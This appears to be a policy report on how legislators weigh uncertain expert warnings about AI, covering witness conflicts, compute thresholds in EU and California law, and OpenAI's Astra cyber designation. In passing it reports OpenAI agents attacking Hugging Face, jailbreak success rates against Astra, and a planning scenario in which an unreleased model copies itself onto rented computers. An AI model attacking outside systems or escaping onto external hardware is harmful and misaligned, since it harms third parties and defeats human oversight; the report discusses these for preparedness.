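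Hinton's deadline is hard to test, because if September 2027 passes without safeguards or a disaster, he could still be right that Congress had missed its chance. He had previously put the chance that AI causes human extinction within three decades at 10% to 20%, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Sets Briefing on 'Extraordinary Dangers' Posed by Breakneck AI Development*. That figure is also very uncertain, but it is for a specific event and period, and a senator can ask what it is based on. Hinton is also a senior adviser to the International AI Safety Report, where his opinion is one of many and has to pass review.

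Kennedy responded that even a 1% chance of AI becoming an independent and superior species would be enough for Congress to take it seriously. Someone who doubts Hinton's deadline can still accept that argument, but it doesn't settle what Congress should do or how much it should spend.

### What the messengers stand to gain

Even government experts mainly see the test results that AI companies choose to share, according to the United Nations report. These companies can have reasons to alarm policymakers as well as to reassure them. A warning can advertise how powerful a product is, and a large company may find expensive rules easier to bear than its smaller rivals do. So a committee can't assume that a company's warning is honest just because it seems bad for business.

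In September, Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and gave up his equity to say publicly that AI developers believe their technology could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Giving up the equity suggests that he meant what he said, but not that he was right. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, reports that dozens of members of Congress then called for urgent action. One senior Democrat on a House committee was unconvinced, saying that people who make "extreme predictions like that" usually undermine their own credibility. These reactions give some support to both sides of the dispute over hedging, since the same stark warning prompted some legislators to call for action and put off another.

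Campaign groups need legislators to believe that the danger is close enough to justify their policy. The Associated Press reported that a group called Irreplaceable started a seven-figure campaign in December to halt all work on the most advanced AI. The group's evidence may be sound, but it has little reason to publicise results that make the danger look distant. Sceptics face similar pressures. Someone who has spent years calling the danger exaggerated would find it embarrassing to change their mind, and think tanks on both sides have donors. A committee that asks Tegmark who funds his institute should ask Atkinson the same question.

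Governments have interests of their own. President Trump regards AI as vital to international competition and the stock market. In a foreword to the International AI Safety Report, the British minister for AI hopes the report will build trust and help people adopt the technology. The legislators who organise hearings and briefings aren't neutral either. Sanders already wanted to pause advanced AI development when he chose the speakers for his briefing, and Hawley had announced a bill on AI companies' liability the day before his hearing.

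### Disclosure, opposing witnesses and public expertise

Committees could ask each witness to disclose their funding, any shares in AI companies and their earlier forecasts on the same subject. These disclosures would show which way a witness might be biased, but not how far to discount the testimony, and they wouldn't reveal results that a company keeps private. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, told Hawley's subcommittee that Congress should require evaluations during a model's development and internal use, and should make companies preserve their agents' chain of thought. The White House has given leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. An auditor hired by the developer may see more than a committee would, but also has a reason to please the client.

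Inviting witnesses who disagree makes each person's assumptions easier to notice. Sanders's briefing would have been more informative with someone who thought Hinton was wrong, even if they convinced no one. But one witness on each side can make a nine-to-one split among experts look even. The chair could correct this by starting with a survey of expert opinion, then asking each witness for a probability and the evidence that would change it.

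A committee still needs someone who can understand the answers. The United Nations report finds that most governments, even in advanced economies, lack the technical staff to keep up with AI, and suggests lending technical experts to regulators. Congress had its own Office of Technology Assessment until 1995, when it stopped funding the office. The senior Democrat who dismissed Coxon's warning told Solender that "it would be a waste" to have staff learn about AI in depth if a special committee could do that work.

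Senator John Hickenlooper has proposed a select committee on AI. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, said that taking AI away from existing committees "makes no sense" (WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*). A select committee could afford specialists that 20 separate committees could not. Other members would then probably follow its judgment, so its reports would need to state how sure it was of its findings. Committees on health or defence would still need someone who could tell whether a general finding about AI applied to a hospital or a weapon.

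A public institute can test models itself instead of relying on what companies disclose, but it needs protection from its own government. The US centre that does this work belongs to the Commerce Department. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that the centre's staff had begun answering informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about its independence. The three main bills before Congress would put a new AI regulator in the same department, while a bill by Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal would have the Energy Department test advanced models. The president appoints the heads of both departments, so moving the work wouldn't remove the risk. Congress could reduce it by requiring the institute to send its full results to the relevant committees when it sends them to the White House.

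## Rules written under uncertainty

An AI regulation has to state which models it covers. An adviser can tell a minister that models trained with more compute are usually more capable, but a drafter has to set an exact threshold. A model just above the threshold then has duties that a nearly identical model just below it does not. Drafters can still reflect some of the uncertainty in the rule by deciding who has to prove what, when the threshold is reviewed and what other evidence counts.

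### The numbers in the law

Most of these rules use compute thresholds, which are amounts of training compute above which a legal duty applies. The rationale is that scaling laws link more compute to lower loss, and models with lower loss tend to do better across many tasks. Scaling laws don't identify an amount of compute at which a model becomes dangerous, so policymakers have to choose the figure.

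The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. That threshold had not changed as of 27 July 2026, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*. The total includes compute used for fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data, according to the Service Desk's *Recital 111*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble. California's SB 53, a transparency law for leading developers, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ FLOP.

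| Measure | Threshold | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | In force |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | In force since January 2026 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Rescinded |
| California's SB 1047 | $100 million in training costs | Vetoed in 2024 |

In July 2026, the EU postponed its rules for many high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and credit assessment. The duties for general-purpose models stayed on schedule, as the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) explains.

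The European Commission can change the EU figure by a delegated act, a form of secondary law, without reopening the AI Act. The Act requires it to do so "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the Act has no formula for automatic adjustment, and cites a proposal to raise the figure to 10²⁶ and review it periodically. California's legislature can change the state's figure by passing another law.

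The EU threshold is also flexible. The Commission can designate a model below it, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, based on factors such as the model's tools, autonomy and number of users. The developer of a model above it can contest the presumption of systemic risk by showing that the model's capabilities don't present one, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The threshold therefore mainly determines who has to produce the evidence. This is a sensible way to handle ignorance, because the developer knows most about the model. But developers will find it hard to prove that a model lacks an ability, since failing a test doesn't show that the ability is absent.

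People who agree on compute as the measure can still disagree widely about where to set the limit. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Four of them would ban training above a set limit, and these limits range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, a factor of a thousand.

### Why legislators count compute

Before training starts, a developer knows roughly how much compute a model will need, because it has to reserve the chips. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* reproduces the part of the EU AI Act that relies on this. A developer must notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks of reaching the compute threshold, or of learning that a model will reach it. Bommasani and colleagues compare four kinds of threshold and show that the alternatives to compute mostly give less warning or fit the purpose badly.

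| What the law measures | When the figure is known | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The company, such as its number of staff | Before training | Small firms can build influential models |
| The cost of training, such as compute | Before training, as an estimate | Says little about how people will use the model |
| The model's test results | After training | Experts dispute which tests to trust |
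| The model's impact, such as its number of users | After release | Developers of open models may not know it |

A capability threshold is closer to what legislators worry about, but it would be harder to apply. Suppose a law covered models that complete 40-hour software tasks half the time. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so neither Anthropic nor a regulator could have said with confidence whether the law applied to the model.

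Compute is easier to count, though the count is less exact than a statute makes it look. The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, published by the Commission's research centre, describes two methods for estimating it. One uses the model's size and the amount of training data. The other uses the hardware, multiplying the number of chips, the running time, each chip's top speed and the share of that speed the chips achieve.

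The last of these is the hardest to estimate. *Thomson* (2026), a technical paper on a family of AI models, applies the hardware method and estimates 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP for the larger model. That is about 2.2 times the result of assuming that the chips ran at 30% of their top speed. The choice made no legal difference, since both results are far below the EU threshold of 10²⁵. But a correction of the same size could raise another developer's estimate from 6 × 10²⁴ to 1.3 × 10²⁵, and that developer would then be covered. At 30%, 10,000 of the chips in the paper's example would reach the EU threshold in about 17 days and California's in about five and a half months.

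Outsiders must also be able to check the count. Bommasani and colleagues note that companies that run data centres may be able to verify compute, but outsiders may have no way to observe how much data a developer used. They warn that an earlier AI rule in New York largely failed because companies decided for themselves whether it covered them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that no existing regime has an independent technical way to confirm that developers report their compute accurately and disclose every training run. The EU's AI Office gained powers in July to demand information and carry out inspections, which should help it check the runs it knows about.

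### GPT-5 and the model before it

Regulators who rely on a compute threshold can misjudge a model, as OpenAI's GPT-5 shows. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than the earlier GPT-4.5, although it does better on many useful tasks, including coding and search. A regulator who ranked the two by compute would have expected GPT-4.5 to do better.

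Until recently, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. In 2024, researchers found ways of training models to reason that made extra post-training far more productive. Epoch AI estimates that these methods let a developer cut pre-training roughly tenfold without losing performance. In its example, a model that would have needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training needs only $20 million of pre-training with the same post-training. OpenAI could have applied the methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but this would have taken more time and experiments, and competitors were pressing it to release something soon.

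The same saving could take a model below a legal threshold. Suppose pre-training takes 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and post-training takes a hundredth of that, which puts the model above the threshold in California's SB 53. Cutting pre-training compute tenfold would reduce the total to about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The model would perform as well as before, but it would now be below SB 53's threshold and still above the EU's.

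These are estimates from limited data, and the saving varies by task. They also cover only the final training run, and OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included. Epoch AI also asks whether the compute used to train a large model should count towards a smaller one that learns from its output. It expected GPT-5 to be an exception, because the new methods started from a small base and developers would soon need larger budgets again. Ranking OpenAI's models by compute may therefore give the right order again, but a statute also has to work for the exceptions.

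A model's abilities also depend on the compute it uses after training, while answering. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviews existing and emerging regulatory regimes and finds that none attaches a duty to this compute. It suggests that an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers at once might take only 10²⁴ in one that reasons at length or tries many answers. The paper offers these figures as a possibility, without measurements. If they are even roughly right, a customer with a large budget could get such abilities from a model that its developer never had to report.

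A fixed threshold also covers more models every year. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year, or tenfold in roughly 17 months. The EU Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The largest runs have passed 10²⁶ FLOP, so a model just over the Act's 10²⁵ threshold may no longer meet that definition. Raising the threshold to 10²⁶ would release such models from unnecessary duties, but it would also release efficiently trained models that are close to the frontier.

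Bommasani and colleagues conclude that legislators shouldn't rely on training compute alone, and that it may work best as an easy first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely. The threshold for such a filter can be low because a false alarm only leads to an extra test, whereas a false alarm does far more harm if crossing the threshold means a ban.

### What "cannot rule out" set in motion

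Companies also write rules for themselves, and some of these take effect before anyone has proved that a model is dangerous. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI calls a model critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

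The model had performed well enough in early tests that OpenAI couldn't rule out the highest level, and the company was still assessing it. OpenAI gave no probability, so a legislator could not tell whether it thought the chance was 5% or 90%. But "cannot rule out" was more than a routine disclaimer, because OpenAI had tested the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol for the same abilities and placed it one level lower, at "High".

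OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all uses of the model as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework requires. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model did meet the critical threshold. In expert-led tests, Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks. OpenAI released it as GPT-6 Astra two days later, according to the company's *Safety overview* (2026). The company planned to limit the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers at first.

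The precaution turned out to be justified, and OpenAI had started on the safeguards 25 days before it had its answer. OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks that summer because its agents had attacked Hugging Face, so the designation did not cause every delay. Astra was not involved in the attack.

The designation also shifted the uncertainty from what the model could do to how well its safeguards worked. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into helping with forbidden cyber work, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If an attacker tried ten such requests and each had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one would get through about 59% of the time. Other layers of protection, such as software that monitors conversations, should stop some of these. OpenAI judged the combined safeguards sufficient for release. To check that judgment,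 a legislator would have to ask for evidence about the whole system.

A law could use the same approach and apply safeguards until a developer has good evidence that they aren't needed. Developers would then gain by testing more thoroughly, whereas a law that applies only after someone has proved a danger rewards those who test less. But some harmless models would face restrictions. The law would have to state how much evidence is enough, because no number of failed attempts can strictly rule out an ability. It would also have to name someone to judge the evidence. For Astra, OpenAI wrote the definition, led the assessment and decided that its own safeguards were adequate.

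### If-then commitments

OpenAI's framework is an example of an if-then commitment, in which a developer decides in advance to apply specific safeguards if a model reaches a certain capability. Nobody has to forecast when that will happen, so people who expect the capability in 2028 and people who expect it in 2050 can accept the same commitment. Those who expect it late should consider the commitment a small burden.

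The commitment still depends on someone noticing that the condition has been met. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* notes that developers' published thresholds differ substantially and that there is no reliable way to confirm whether a model has crossed one. Companies can also weaken their commitments under pressure from competitors. In February 2026, Anthropic revised its policy so that any slowdown depends on rivals taking measures that others can verify. The change is understandable, because a company that stops alone may only lose customers to a less careful one. But it would have left a government that had relied on the earlier promise without that protection.

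Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, proposes a public registry of response plans. Developers, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each state what would trigger action, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. An independent panel would choose the scenarios for these plans. Companies might post a bond and lose it if they failed to act when their own trigger was met.

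The proposal draws on experiments in which players had to contribute together to avoid a disaster. When they didn't know where the danger point was, cooperation collapsed, even among people who wanted it to succeed. A registry would let each party see what the others had promised to do, though it wouldn't show where the danger point is. Mengesha acknowledges that companies have reasons to resist, because precise triggers reduce their freedom and false alarms damage their credibility. Nobody has yet tried such a registry for AI.

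### Duties that produce evidence

Legislators can also require companies to report what goes wrong, so that the next version of the law is based on better evidence. SB 53 has imposed such a duty since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will do so from January 2027.

Bommasani and colleagues studied reporting systems in aviation, medicine and computer security. They recommend starting with a short, tightly defined list of harms, because important reports get lost among trivial ones if the list is too broad. The agency should then read the reports for surprises and widen the list. California has similarly extended its data breach law several times as new threats appeared. Bommasani and colleagues also recommend requiring developers to report and letting users report voluntarily, since a developer may never hear about harm that a customer sees.

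Requiring people to report AI incidents doesn't guarantee a reliable count. Doctors and companies have often failed to report bad reactions to vaccines even when the law required it. Suppose 100 serious AI incidents happen every year, and people report 20% in the first year and 40% in the second. The official total doubles from 20 to 40, although nothing has become more dangerous. An adviser should explain to a committee that better reporting can raise the total in this way before the first figures come out, while nobody has a stake in them.

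Someone also has to read the reports. The US system of mandatory cyber incident reporting is estimated to cost billions of dollars over ten years, though Bommasani and colleagues think the benefits are probably much larger. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* warns that reporting laws assume a government can trace the cause of an incident, contain it and repair the damage, but don't provide for that capacity.

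### Preparing for more than one future

Governments usually rank risks by likelihood and impact to decide what to prepare for. An influenza pandemic topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the country was still badly prepared for COVID-19. Its plans didn't allow for spread by people without symptoms, which is how COVID-19 often spread.

The two-year limit on emerging risks in the UK's National Security Risk Assessment can exclude AI from such a ranking altogether. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* cites sources for this limit that include a 2018 article and a 2021 parliamentary report, so officials should check the current practice. Two years is very little time to make a law. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and the Act will take full effect in 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). If work on a similar law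 began only when a risk entered the assessment, two years ahead, and took as long, the law would take effect about five years too late.

An alternative is robust decision making, which tests each policy against hundreds of plausible futures and looks for policies that work acceptably in most of them. A team led by Mengesha tried a small version for AI. In one of its scenarios, an unreleased model copies itself onto rented computers. Even without knowing how likely this is, officials can ask who would detect it, which agency would take charge and whether anyone has the legal power to shut the computers down.

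The team listed 65 things a government might need to be able to do and 28 scenarios, but had time to rate only 13 of the 65, each at most twice. Coordinating agencies and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under nearly every way of setting priorities, and 12 of the 13 needed preparation in advance. The researchers treat these rankings as illustrative. The method identifies what a government should be able to do but not when to pay for it, so legislation would need an if-then trigger or a review date to settle the timing.

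### What to tell the drafter

An adviser who gives a drafter a number should also explain what it is based on, how far off it could be and when it will go out of date. For a clause covering models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, the explanation could look like this.

| The drafter's question | The adviser's answer |
|---|---|
| Why this number? | Models trained with more compute do better on average. Nobody has found a danger that begins at 10²⁶. |
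| How accurately can a developer count it? | To within a factor of about two in some cases, so a model reported at anywhere from 4.5 × 10²⁵ to 2.2 × 10²⁶ could belong on either side. |
| How well does it track capability? | Better post-training may produce the same performance with about a tenth of the compute, and the count leaves out compute used while answering. |
| How long will it last? | If the largest runs keep growing fivefold a year, one that is at the threshold today will have successors ten times larger in about 17 months. |

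The clause should specify how to count training compute, including what share of the chips' top speed to assume, so that two developers with the same hardware report the same figure. It should let the regulator add a model below the threshold on the basis of test results, and let a developer above it argue for an exemption. It should also name who can change the number and set a date for the first review. At fivefold annual growth, the largest runs would be about 3,000 times bigger after five years, so waiting that long for a review would be far too late. Growth may well slow before then, but an annual review takes little work if nothing needs to change.

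The adviser should also ask what the clause is for. If legislators want to keep AI from helping hackers, a developer's duties should depend on tests of its models' hacking ability, and compute should only be used to choose which models to test. If they worry about a system that millions of people rely on, the number of users is a better measure. Stating the purpose in the law makes it easier for a later regulator to replace the measure when it stops working. Raising a compute threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations wouldn't help if training compute no longer indicated what models can do.
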